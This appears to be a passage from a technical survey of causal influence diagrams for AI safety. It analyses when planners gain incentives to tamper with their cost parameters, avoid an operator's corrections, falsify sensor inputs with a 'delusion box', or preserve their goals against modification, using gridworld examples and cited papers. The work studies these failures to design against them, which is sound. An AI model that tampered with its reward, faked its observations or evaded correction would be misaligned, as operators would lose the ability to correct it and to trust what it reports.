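"Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams" (2019) compares the main proposals for safe AI at the time, which often differ in what determines the system's cost. In reward modelling, a system learns its cost function from a person's feedback on what it has done. The graph has the arrows preferences → feedback → cost, and the system's past behaviour also has arrows to the feedback, so there is a path from the system's actions to its cost through the feedback. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a system work towards a goal that only the person knows. The cost depends directly on the person's preferences, and the system has to infer it from what the person does. This graph has no path through feedback, although the person's actions still affect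 the state that both of them care about.

The same program can need different diagrams in different jobs. A system that predicts share prices may learn from records that its predictions could not have affected. But if people trade on its forecasts and the resulting prices determine its score, the diagram needs a path from the forecast through the market to the score. The system could then forecast that a company will be worthless within a week and be right because enough people believed the forecast.

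### One decision or many

The robot arm searches over whole sequences of actions without accounting for what it will observe as it acts. One round of planning is therefore a single decision with many components, and the single-decision theorems apply to it. But the arm replans after each action, perhaps with a different camera view or a new goal photograph.

The diagram can cover the planner's whole working life with a single choice of policy at the start, as Everitt and colleagues allow for a Markov decision process, the standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. All the planner's actions are downstream of the policy node, so the test will find a path through the operator if any action at any time could affect the operator and so change the cost. The drawback is that the planner may never make such a choice. A planner that minimises its cost afresh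 at each step, perhaps under new cost parameters, may not behave like one that commits to the best policy for its whole life.

The other way is to give each replanning step its own decision node. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proved the first complete graphical test for graphs with several decisions, but the test covers only value of information and requires the graph to be soluble. A graph is soluble if the planner can find the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed at earlier ones. To check this, one gives every decision an extra parent that represents its rule. The graph is soluble if one can order the decisions so that, for each decision, the earlier rules are d-separated from the downstream costs, given the decision and its observations. A planner that remembers all its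 past decisions and observations meets this condition, and so does one that observes the full current state of a Markov decision process.

The test deletes information links that carry nothing useful, repeating this because deleting one link can make another useless. The graph admits value of information for a chance node X exactly when the link from X to the decision remains at the end.

Proving that a surviving link can matter was harder with several decisions than with one. Suppose a cost is 0 if the planner's final output matches a random bit X, and 1 otherwise. The planner could observe X at an early decision and pass it on, but if it can also find out X at a later decision, it can output the bit then and doesn't need the early observation. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt solve this by making the later decision reveal the earlier one. Their model contains a hidden string of random bits,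 and the early decision determines which of them the planner sees. At the later decision, the planner must state the position and value of one bit. It can be sure only of the bit it saw, so it states that bit's position, which reveals the early decision. The cost can then penalise an early decision that doesn't match X, which makes it valuable to observe X at the early decision.

The theorem does not cover a planner's observations of its own past decisions. If the same early decision is always optimal, observing it does not improve a later decision, even when the graph has the paths the test requires. The test does apply to an assistant that receives a suggested action from a person at every step. Van Merwijk and colleagues show that each suggestion can have value of information, which makes precise the claim that such a system can use a person's orders to learn what that person wants.

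A planner that sees only part of the state and forgets earlier readings may have an insoluble graph. In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) studied a proposed test for such graphs. They proved that some of its conditions are necessary, meaning that an observation can matter when those conditions fail, but could not prove that the rest are necessary.

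The theory is least complete for the properties that matter most when a planner has an operator. The 2022 paper leaves value of control, response incentives and instrumental control incentives to future work for diagrams with several decisions. The single-decision test can still rule out an incentive at one of many decisions. But when the path it checks for is present, no theorem in these papers guarantees that some choice of numbers produces the incentive in a planner that makes all its decisions well.

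*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) offers a more convenient way to draw repeated decisions. A structural causal decision process consists of a causal model of one period, a rule that turns variables at the end of a period into the starting variables of the next, and a discount factor. For example, a person who saves money carries wealth from one period to the next. If people also get used to spending, so that the same purchases please them less after a year of high spending, past spending has to carry over too. Benthall and Lujan call the variables that connect two parts of a model the bridge.

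One can provably solve the later part first if the bridge is d-separated from the later utilities, given the later decisions and what the person observes when making them. With 1,000 possible policies in each part and ten possible values for the bridge, a naive search compares a million combinations, while the two-stage search needs about 11,000 evaluations. For a planner, the condition determines what a model of one step must track. If the planner's earlier requests reduce the operator's patience, and its later utilities depend on that patience, the bridge must include it.

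Benthall and Lujan's framework also treats memory as a variable like any other. In one example, a consumer can't tell temporary income from lasting income and can choose to pay for a more accurate memory of past observations. Treating memory this way suits planners with limited memory better than the usual models do, since those assume a system combines all its past observations into a proper estimate of the state. So far, the framework covers only a single decision-maker, and Benthall and Lujan do not extend the incentive tests to it.

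### Checking the graph against the system

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) proposes experiments for identifying which nodes of a graph are decisions and which are utilities. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not move if the pipe were wider.

In the main example, a mouse can go left or right on ice. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore leads to the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start going left.

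To record such changes, Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable to each node, which sets how the node depends on its parents. The experimenter then does the following:

1. Change one mechanism while holding all the others except one fixed, and see whether that one responds. If it does, draw an arrow between the two mechanisms.
2. To find out whether the mouse values a variable for its own sake, cut that variable off from everything it affects and repeat the change. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in how slippery the ice is. Its position was only a means.
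3. Cut the mouse's choice off from its effects. If the mouse then stops adapting altogether, it was adapting for the sake of those effects, and the choice is a decision node.

This procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. The most demanding is that every agent responds optimally to every change the experimenter makes. Another is that the decisions and utilities of separate agents form separate groups. This assumption fails when a person and a robot share a goal. The procedure then labels them as one agent, which is a problem for studying what a planner might do to its operator.

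By this definition, a thermostat is an agent only together with its designers, who would have built it differently if turning on the heater cooled the room. A trained policy that no longer learns usually counts as one only together with its training process. A planner can qualify by itself, because if someone changes its world model so that actions have different effects, it searches again and may choose differently without retraining.

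The procedure also exposes errors in published diagrams. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues considered a system that recommends posts and might change its users' opinions to make their clicks easier to predict. They suggested scoring it on the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. Their graph has no path from the recommendation through the user's changed opinions to the score, so the test rules out an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. But suppose that the click predictor learned from past users whose opinions had already shifted in response to recommendations. A change in how people react would then change the predictor, and through it the best policy, although the graph looks exactly the same. (Everitt and colleagues did warn that the predictor must not absorb such effects, and suggested training it on posts offered one at a time.)

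Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical analysis is reliable only if nothing but the decisions adapts to how other parts of the system work. LeCun's proposed planner does not meet this condition, because its critic learns from past states and the costs that followed them. If operators began to react differently to the planner's requests, further training would change the costs the critic predicts. A diagram that shows the critic as a fixed function of the state omits this dependence.

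A second error is dividing one system into several. In an actor-critic system, the actor takes the action that the critic rates highest, and the critic tries to rate actions accurately. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had questioned causal influence diagrams because of a plausible-looking diagram in which only the critic is an agent. That diagram has no path from the critic's decision through the state of the world to the critic's utility, so the test would rule out an incentive to influence the world, even though the system as a whole clearly tries to influence it. Kenton and colleagues get the expected answer from a coarser diagram with one decision for the whole system. A planner with separate modules for proposing and scoring actions should also be drawn with one decision.

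The choice of variables matters here too. If the modeller leaves out the true utility, the procedure labels its parents as utilities. For a planner that minimises a stored number, omitting that number from the diagram could therefore lead the procedure to identify the sensor reading as the planner's utility. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the result also depends on whether the modeller draws the mechanism variables, so the procedure finds an agent in one version of essentially the same model and none in the other. It proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness in place of a yes-or-no answer. This objection is less serious for a planner than for a system of unknown design, because the planner's designers know where the decision and the cost function are.

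### What the world model has learned

Designers who know the decision and the cost still have to find out which arrows the learned function L contains. Accurate past predictions aren't enough to show this. Holtman describes a world model that predicts the planner's movements from information about the planner's own computer, without using the action that the planner is trying out. Such a model could fit every past observation perfectly, but in the planning world no arrow would lead from the decision to anything, so all plans would have the same predicted cost. Random exploration and a preference for simpler models help to prevent this.

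Benthall and Lujan note the strong case that a system needs causal representations to cope when conditions change. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that if a system performs nearly as well as possible across a wide enough range of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Their proof covers tasks such as diagnosis, in which the decision doesn't alter the facts that determine whether it was right, so it leaves out the arrows from a planner's actions to the world. In 2025, Richens and colleagues proved that, in fully observed environments, a system able to achieve a wide range of goals with many steps must contain a model that predicts the effects of its actions, and that one can extract this model from its behaviour. A system that pursues only immediate goals need not contain such a model.

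A planner has a predictive model by design, so the second theorem is mainly relevant to how complete that model must be. If the planner succeeds at many long tasks whose outcome depends on people's reactions, its model probably includes those reactions. Its designers therefore can't assume that the path through the operator will be missing from the planning world, and would have to remove it deliberately.

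The graph may also change while the planner is running. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time, and Benthall and Lujan's process does not solve this because it repeats the same model in every period. For instrumental control incentives, a cautious modeller can draw every arrow that might appear during the time of interest. If this larger graph has no path from the decision through the operator to the cost, none of the smaller graphs has one either. But a planner with a general-purpose world model might influence almost anything, so the graph would need so many arrows that the test would rule out very little.

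## Incentives to change the cost function

A planner that can act on the physical world may be able to act on the file or chip that holds its cost parameters. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this possibility with a diagram that has a separate node θ_t for the parameters at each time step. The cost at time t is then

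C_t = C(S_t; θ_t).

The next parameters, θ_{t+1}, depend on the present ones, on the current state and action, and on θ\*, the parameters that the operator intends. The dependence on θ\* allows for corrections by the operator, and the dependence on the action allows for interference by the planner. The first action can now reach a later cost in two ways:

- A_1 → S_2 → C_2, through the state of the world
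- A_1 → θ_2 → C_2, through the parameters

Operators generally care about the state of the world, so they want the planner to lower its cost through S_2. But because of the path through θ_2, the diagram also admits an instrumental control incentive on the parameters. This incentive disappears if the parameters already give every state the lowest possible cost, because no change to them could then lower the cost further.

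Everitt and colleagues collect several examples, some of them real. In some versions of Super Mario, a particular sequence of moves lets a player run arbitrary code, which a capable system could use to set its own score. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains, and the rats kept pressing the button that stimulated them, even forgetting to eat and sleep. A hypothetical example is a robot that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own.

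A planner can also influence its parameters legitimately, for instance by going to the operator for a correction. Everitt and colleagues therefore start from the conditions under which the operator expects the stored parameters to end up matching the intended ones, typically that the planner does not rewrite the file or interfere with the feedback that updates it. They define tampering as making one of these conditions fail. The arrows alone can't distinguish tampering from legitimate influence, since a welcome correction and a rewritten file both give the path A → θ → C. Someone has to specify which part of the world counts as the cost function and which influences on it are acceptable. Exploiting a badly chosen cost function without changing it is not tampering.

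### Rocks and diamonds

To illustrate the problem, Everitt and colleagues use a gridworld, a small simulated world made of square tiles. The planner pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them, and its cost at each step depends on what is in the goal area:

C_t = −(θ_diamond,t × diamonds in goal area + θ_rock,t × rocks in goal area).

Each parameter is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile in the grid. Stepping on the tile flips the parameter. Another tile represents the operator, who wants diamonds. The parameters start at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. When the planner visits the operator, they change to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The planner tampers if it avoids the operator or steps on a parameter tile.

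A planner that minimises the cost it will actually receive sets both parameters to +1 and then collects rocks and diamonds alike.

A reduced version makes the reasons easy to check by hand. It is simplest to count in points, where one point is a cost of −1, so the planner picks the plan with the most points. The planner chooses a route, then pushes things into the goal area, and gets its points at the end. Each push can move a rock, a diamond or one of each. There are three routes:

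- Going past the operator, who corrects the parameters, leaves time for three pushes.
- A detour around the operator leaves time for two pushes, with the parameters still at +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond.
- A stop at the diamond parameter's tile sets both parameters to +1 and leaves time for two pushes.

If the parameters in force at the end determine the points, the planner would get 3 points by seeing the operator and then pushing three diamonds, 2 points by taking the detour and then pushing two rocks, and 4 points by stopping at the tile and then pushing two rocks and two diamonds. It therefore tampers by stopping at the tile. Under the operator's intended parameters, the result is worth nothing because the two rocks cancel out the two diamonds.

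### Judging the future by the present parameters

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function. It carries out a rewrite only once it has proved that doing so gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. The utility function in force at that moment sets the standard, so a new utility function has to be better by the measure of the old one. Everitt and colleagues think that Schmidhuber may have been the first to come across the tampering problem, and they generalise this solution. At time k, the planner minimises

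Σ C(S_t; θ_k) instead of Σ C(S_t; θ_t), summed over t = k+1, …, m,

where m is the last time step. This is current-cost optimisation, or "current-RF optimization" in the paper, where RF stands for reward function. The planner's action at time k can't change θ_k, which is already in place when the planner chooses. Later parameters no longer enter the sum, so the path A_1 → θ_2 → C_2 is gone.

The method suits model-based planners because they can apply a cost function to states they have only simulated. A system that receives only a reward signal, without access to the function that produces it, can't do this directly.

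Current-cost optimisation protects the cost formula but not its inputs. Schmidhuber's typical utility function adds up reward signals from outside. He notes that if the task is to activate a pleasure centre as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs.

With the new sum, the planner at time 1 evaluates every outcome using θ_1, but at time 2 it will plan again using θ_2. If the parameters change in between, it may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then clear them out again to make room for diamonds. Economists and computer scientists call this time-inconsistent behaviour. The states S_t in the sum depend on the planner's later actions, so the designers have to decide whether its predictions should account for the change of plan.

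### Two kinds of current-cost planner

A TI-considering planner predicts that different parameters will lead it to act differently later. (TI stands for time inconsistency.) Its algorithm works backwards from the end:

1. For the last decision, go through every possible state and every possible setting of the parameters. For each combination, find the action that has the lowest expected cost by that setting.
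2. Move back one step. For each state, setting and action, predict the next state and the next setting, and look up what the planner would do from there.
3. Add up the costs of the states that follow, using the setting at this earlier step throughout, and record the action with the lowest total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 back to the present, then take the action recorded for the actual state and the actual parameters.

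In the reduced gridworld, this planner predicts that after a correction it would push three diamonds, which its current parameters value at −3 points. Stopping at the tile is worth 0 points, because the planner would then push diamonds as well as rocks. The detour is worth 2 points, so the planner takes it, avoiding the operator, and pushes rocks.

A TI-ignoring planner plans as if its present parameters were going to govern all its later actions. Its algorithm is much shorter:

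1. For each possible policy, predict the states that would follow, without predicting the parameters.
2. Add up the costs of those states by the present parameters.
3. Take the first action of the policy with the lowest total, and plan again at the next step with whatever parameters are then in force.

This planner expects to push rocks on every route, so it expects 3 points from the route past the operator and 2 from each of the others. It goes past the operator, the parameters change, and at the next step it makes a new plan and pushes three diamonds. The correction happens because the planner wrongly predicted that it would still push rocks after passing the operator.

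| | Past the operator | Detour | Parameter tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters afterwards (rock, diamond) | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | +1, +1 |
| What the planner then pushes | 3 diamonds | 2 rocks | 2 rocks, 2 diamonds |
| Points by the parameters then in force | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Points a TI-considering planner predicts | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| Points a TI-ignoring planner predicts | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Points by the intended parameters | 3 | −2 | 0 |

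The full gridworld has the same outcome. An optimal TI-considering planner gathers rocks and avoids both the operator and the parameter tiles. An optimal TI-ignoring planner gathers diamonds and neither avoids the operator nor changes the tiles.

In the diagram for the TI-considering planner, each time step has its own decision-maker with its own cost, because θ_1 and θ_2 may differ. The path that remains is

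A_1 → θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → C(S_3; θ_1).

The first decision can change the parameters (θ_2) and, through them, the second decision (A_2), which changes a state that affects the first decision-maker's cost. The TI-ignoring planner plans with a model that has no arrow from θ_2 to A_2, so θ_2 doesn't affect the cost in that model.

However, the TI-ignoring planner passes the operator only because that route is the quickest. If the detour left time for three pushes and the route past the operator left time for two, the planner would take the detour and push rocks, and nobody would correct it. If stopping at the tile took no extra time, the planner would expect 3 points from that route too and might tamper by chance. So the planner accepts corrections but has no reason to seek them, and an operator may have to go to the planner to correct it.

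LeCun's planning loop is TI-ignoring because it plans every later action as if the present cost function will still apply. For the robot arm, the goal photograph is part of the cost parameters. When the arm plans how to match one photograph, its search includes no step at which a new photograph changes how it moves. The arm's designers did not aim for this property, and they could lose it by adding a component that predicts the arm's own future behaviour.

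### The argument that systems protect their goals

The TI-considering planner avoids the operator for a reason familiar to AI safety researchers. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A system's later actions will serve whatever goal it has then, so its present goal is more likely to be achieved if the system keeps it. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a system that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a chess robot resists a change that would make it play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess.

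The argument assumes that the system judges the future by its present goal and foresees that a different goal would change what it does. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved what happens with and without these two premises. They deliberately overestimate the system's powers by assuming that it can make any change to itself at any time and knows what the change would do.

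Without the first premise, the system evaluates each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. They call such a system hedonistic, and show that its best policy is to install a function that gives everything the maximum utility. In their example, a chess program discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it submit a command instead of a move. The command makes its utility always equal to 1. From then on, every move is equally good, and the program only has to make sure that nobody changes the function back.

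Without the second premise, the system uses its current utility function but predicts that its later actions will follow its current policy. Everitt, Filan and colleagues call such a system ignorant and prove that it is indifferent to self-modification, so it may modify itself by accident.

A system that meets both premises is called realistic, a term later changed to TI-considering. The chess program would then leave its utility function alone because it would foresee that changing it would lead to worse chess. Bill Hibbard had already shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an optimal system won't modify itself if it requires a strict gain to do so. The 2016 theorem drops that requirement. It shows that a realistic system only makes changes after which it still acts optimally by its original utility function, regardless of how it breaks ties. Designers therefore don't need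 to add a penalty for self-modification, which could also block useful changes such as making the code run faster.

An ignorant system and a TI-ignoring planner evaluate their plans in the same way. The 2016 paper treats this as a fault, while the 2021 paper treats it as an advantage where the operator needs to be able to change the parameters. The papers disagree because they make different assumptions about the original goal. In 2016, Everitt, Filan and colleagues assumed that the initial utility function captured what people wanted, so they measured performance by it. In the 2021 gridworld, the initial parameters are wrong and the operator is right.

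Suppose the parameters in the reduced gridworld are correct from the start. The quickest route leaves time for three pushes but crosses a faulty tile that reverses both parameters, while a detour leaves time for two. The TI-ignoring planner predicts a total of 3 for the quick route and 2 for the detour, so it takes the quick route and then pushes three rocks instead of three diamonds. The TI-considering planner predicts −3 and 2, so it takes the detour and pushes two diamonds. These predicted totals are the same as before, and only the operator's intentions have changed. Everitt and colleagues therefore see the choice of design as depending on whether it matters more that the planner protects its parameters from accidents or that the operator can change them. In most real projects the first version of a cost function is probably wrong somewhere, which favours the TI-ignoring design, with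 separate safeguards against accidental damage.

Protecting the original goal can also interfere with learning. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that if designers intend a utility function to change as the system learns about people's values, a realistic system will try to modify itself to stop learning. If it explores by sometimes taking random actions, it may also remove that behavior, because random actions usually lower expected utility.

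### Three assumptions behind the results

Everitt and colleagues prove their results about the two designs under three assumptions, each of which corresponds to missing arrows in the diagram.

The parameters are **private** if they affect the world only through the planner's own actions, so that no arrow runs from θ_t to any state. Privacy fails when someone else can read the parameters. A planner might then change them to convince others that it will cooperate, even if its current ones give no weight to cooperation. In one of Omohundro's examples, which he credits to Carl Shulman, a system adds retaliation to its goals and shows this to its enemies as a deterrent. In another, a system that has run out of money lets a marketer pay it to start promoting a product. Privacy also fails if the parameters take up so much memory that deleting some of them would free useful resources, a case Omohundro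 also describes.

The parameters are **uninformative** if they don't help predict the next state once the current state and action are known. This condition could fail if the operator has information that the planner lacks. Suppose the operator has heard that a corridor will be closed tomorrow and would set the cost of entering it accordingly. A TI-considering planner might then spoil its own parameters just to gain information from how the operator repairs them.

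The cost is **state-based** if the cost of a predicted state depends only on that state and the current parameters, not on the parameters in force when the state occurs. Omohundro describes a system that fails this condition because its utility is the total time during which its stored utility function equals zero. Such a system does best by changing the stored function. He calls this case obscure, but a designer could create a milder version by adding a term that penalizes any future change to the planner's parameters. That would give even a TI-ignoring planner a reason to stop the operator from changing them.

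If all three assumptions hold, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering planner can have regarding its parameters is to preserve them, in a loose sense. The planner has no incentive to prevent a change if every policy that is optimal under the new parameters was already optimal under the old ones. Doubling both parameters in the gridworld would be such a change.

A TI-ignoring planner needs only privacy and a state-based cost to have no instrumental goal regarding its parameters. Informative parameters don't create such a goal, because the planner assumes it won't look at them when making later decisions. Everitt and colleagues expect that the assumptions will often hold only in part, and offer them as a checklist for judging particular systems. Privacy seems the hardest assumption to guarantee for a planner that works among people, since operators and competitors have good reasons to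 inspect its cost function and react to what they find.

### When part of the cost is learned

LeCun's trainable critic estimates future intrinsic cost. Its weights are also cost parameters, and training changes them continually. The critic stays fixed during a single round of planning, so the planner judges every plan by the current cost function. Whether this removes the incentive to tamper depends on what the critic has learned from.

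Suppose the planner in the reduced gridworld can simulate only its choice of route and relies on a critic to estimate the points that follow. After every run, the gridworld goes back to its original state with the wrong parameters, and the planner has already tried each route a few times. Its trainers could teach the critic in three ways:

- They can use the points that the planner received at the time. The critic then learns 3 for the operator, 2 for the detour and 4 for the tile, and the planner tampers.
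- They can go back to the recorded outcomes and score them afresh by the original parameters. The critic learns −3, 2 and 0, because the planner really did push diamonds after each correction. The planner avoids the operator.
- They can have the critic estimate the best possible continuation by the original parameters. The critic learns 3, 2 and 2, and the planner accepts correction.

So a critic can restore the incentive to change the cost function even though the planner uses only its current one. LeCun's critic learns from stored intrinsic costs, as in the first of these methods. This is another reason for LeCun's rule that the intrinsic cost must be immutable. If an action could alter it to produce lower costs, the critic would learn from those stored costs to favour states from which the planner can take that action.

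Rescoring the records removes the incentive to step on the parameter tile, but the planner still tampers by walking around the operator. The remaining method takes more work because the planner never pushes rocks after a correction, so a world model would have to simulate that behavior. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar contrast between two standard learning algorithms. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the system actually takes next, may be naturally TI-considering, while Q-learning, which learns from the best available next action, may be naturally TI-ignoring.

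Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tried out current-cost optimisation on systems that learn both a critic and a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action. Their method treats every new experience (a state, an action, the reward and the next state) as a proposed change to what the system values:

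1. If the reward is close to what the reward model predicted, the system learns from the experience as usual.
2. Otherwise, the method makes two copies of the system and trains them for the same number of updates, by default 5,000 in the gridworlds. Only one copy learns from the new experience.
3. It simulates how each copy would behave and scores both with the original system's reward model and critic.
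4. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

They tested this on a version of rocks and diamonds with a switch that changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10, while the true goal remains diamonds. An ordinary learner exploited the switch. The screened one did about as well as a system trained on the true reward. Opryshko and colleagues got similar results in three other gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. (One of the gridworlds involves misleading observations, and there the method needed a simulator that tracks the true state.)

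The prediction in step 2 was essential. Comparing the system's behaviour before and after a single update instead did not reliably prevent tampering. The behaviour changed only once the critic had begun to assign it a higher value, and by then the reward model scored it highly too. With a trainable critic, the "current" cost therefore has to be the one from before the system learned from the suspect experience.

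The system also needs some earlier experience without tampering, or it has no sound values to protect. Without that experience, it did no better than the ordinary learner. In one gridworld, 300 training steps in a safe version were enough for every run to succeed. Even with such experience, the method can't reject a behaviour to which the reward model already gives high reward, such as collecting bonuses in a boat race instead of finishing it. The extra computation made training on the robot tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

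A less demanding option is to freeze the reward model after the safe training and keep training only the policy and critic on it. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Freezing the cost function stops the planner from changing it but doesn't correct the errors it already has. In a gridworld where the safe version had always included a supervisor and the full version sometimes didn't, the frozen model made errors and performance collapsed. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model until the predicted reward was far above any reward it could actually achieve.

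The screening method predicts how a change would alter later behaviour and evaluates the result by present values, which makes it a TI-considering design. It should therefore resist good corrections as well as bad ones, and Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated starting point can entrench bad preferences. Their mathematical guarantee also depends on calibration: if the system's estimate of a policy's performance is always within ε of the truth, accepting an experience can reduce true performance by at most 2ε. In the reduced gridworld, the wrong parameters value three diamonds at −3 points when the true value is 3. ε is therefore at least 6, and the guarantee allows a loss of 12 points, although the best and worst outcomes in the table are only 5 points apart. If the operator's correction arrived as a new experience, the method would score the copy that learned from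 it at −3 and the other copy at 2, and would discard the experience. The operator would have to change the reward model directly, bypassing the check.

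## Incentives to falsify the inputs to the cost

A planner that cannot touch its cost parameters may still lower its cost by changing the readings that go into the cost function. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to have arrived, and stops driving. In their diagram, θᴼ stands for the observation function, the relationship between the state of the world and what the sensors report:

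O_t = O(S_t; θᴼ_t) and C_t = C(O_t; θ_t).

The first action now has two routes to the cost that leave the cost parameters θ alone:

- A_1 → S_2 → O_2 → C_2, through the state of the world
- A_1 → θᴼ_2 → O_2 → C_2, through the way the world appears

The diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the observation function because of the second route. Current-cost optimisation does not remove this incentive because it protects only θ.

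Some influence on θᴼ is harmless. For example, a robot changes what it sees when it turns its head. Everitt and colleagues count influence on θᴼ as tampering only if the planner changes the relationship between the observations and the task-relevant features of the world by more than the designers intended. A camera with a photograph placed in front of it still records the photograph accurately, but its picture no longer depends on what is on the table.

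In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, a planner can rewrite its cost by stepping on a tile that flips a parameter. It can falsify an input to the cost by making the goal area look fuller than it is. If the cost ignores rocks that the operator wanted removed, the planner can exploit this badly chosen goal by leaving them there, even though the sensors and the cost function work as built. The observation function is harder to test than the cost function because its input is a state of the world, whereas engineers can run the cost function on any input they like.

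### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical device, called a delusion box, that sits between an agent and its environment. At every step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a function d, and it receives d(o) instead of the true observation o. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would use the device.

The first agent receives its cost as a number among its observations. Suppose this cost lies between 0 and 1 and averages c̄ without the box, and the agent gives probability p to the box's existence. Using the box has an expected cost of at most 1 − p, because a working box can always report a cost of 0. Not using it has an expected cost of at least p·c̄. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

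p > 1/(1 + c̄).

With an average cost of 0.25, it has to be 80% sure, and exploration can make it that sure.

An agent with a goal defined on its observations uses the box to produce those observations sooner. An agent that tries to predict its observations uses the box to make them predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent does not consistently use the box, since it can't learn anything about the world behind the box from the box's output. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove all of them.

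The first agent can falsify the cost number and leave its other observations intact, whereas the goal-seeking and predicting agents have to blind themselves. The first agent also stays active. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case where the environment can also overwrite the agent's code, the first agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Once the box holds its cost at the minimum, the remaining threat is a change to its program.

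### Fake diamonds and shared sensors

Everitt and colleagues put a delusion box into their gridworld. The planner now sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and its cost is minus the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on one special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, and stepping on another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in the same place in the view as the planner moves. Trying to add a fifth fake removes them all.

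Pushing the grid's one real diamond into the goal area can lower the cost to −1 per step. Taping fake diamonds over all four tiles and then walking to the goal area can lower it to −4.

In this gridworld, the planner and the cost function use the same observation, which gives the planner a reason to keep it accurate. The observation also affects later costs through the path O_2 → A_2 → S_3 → O_3 → C_3, because the planner uses it to choose its next action. Suppose a cleaning robot has a cost of 3 an hour for visible mess. Covering its only camera would reduce this to 0, but the robot would then bump into furniture, at a cost of 5 an hour, so it leaves the camera alone. If a separate ceiling camera supplies the reading for the cost, the robot can cover that one and still see where it is going. Everitt and colleagues conclude that separate sensors strengthen the net incentive to tamper.

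This protection lasts only as long as the planner needs the information. A gridworld planner that has memorised the route to the goal area can reach it without seeing. The robot arm in the *V-JEPA 2* experiments uses the same camera to see and to compute its cost, but once a print of the goal photograph fills the camera's view, the arm no longer needs to see the table.

### Costs computed on the whole history

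One remedy is to let the cost depend on everything the planner has observed and done, C_t = C(O_1, A_1, …, O_t; θ_t). This history includes every action the planner has taken, so if some fixed policy reliably completes the task, the designers can assign a low cost to following it and a high cost to any departure. In the gridworld, the planner would receive a low cost only for stepping up, stepping right and stopping.

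This shows that a suitable cost function exists, but anyone who could write it could program the policy directly, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Designers want a cost function that recognises a finished task and leaves the planner to find an efficient way there. Such a function is difficult to write when the planner can influence the evidence.

A history-based cost discourages tampering by assigning it a high value, but the path from the action through θᴼ to the cost remains in the graph. The diagram therefore still admits an incentive to tamper, and the designers depend on having chosen the values well. A history-based cost also fails if the planner can replace the cost function, since the old function can't penalise anything afterwards. Everitt and colleagues would therefore combine it with current-cost optimisation.

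### Costs computed on a belief

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes computing the cost from the planner's beliefs about the world. The planner first infers a model of its environment from its history, and the cost function then takes the model's estimate of the relevant variable as its input.

In one of Hibbard's examples, three hidden on/off variables follow a rule that fails one time in a hundred. The planner observes two of them and can overwrite both readings with any values. Its cost is 1 whenever it guesses the third variable wrong. That variable always equals the previous value of one of the observed variables, so the planner can always guess correctly if it leaves the readings intact. If it overwrites them, it has to extrapolate, and its expected cost rises towards one half, the same as guessing at random. Overwriting has no offsetting benefit, because the cost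 does not depend on the readings themselves, and Hibbard proves that the planner does not do it.

The proof requires some randomness in the world, because a planner that has learned an accurate model of a deterministic world needs no further observations and so has no reason to protect its sensors. The designers must also describe what they care about before the model exists, in terms that will match something in it. When the model has only three variables, "the variable you cannot see" is a sufficient description. But if the cost depends on whether John Smith is healthy, the planner must find both John Smith and health in the model it has built.

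Everitt and colleagues extend the idea beyond Hibbard's examples and find a further condition, which concerns the predictive model that produces the beliefs. Suppose one model encodes 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model encodes it as (0.1, 0.9). A cost function that reads these numbers would now favour the opposite behaviour, although nothing outside has changed. A TI-considering planner foresees this, so it may have an incentive to preserve its predictive model, by the path

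A_1 → next predictive model → A_2 → belief → cost.

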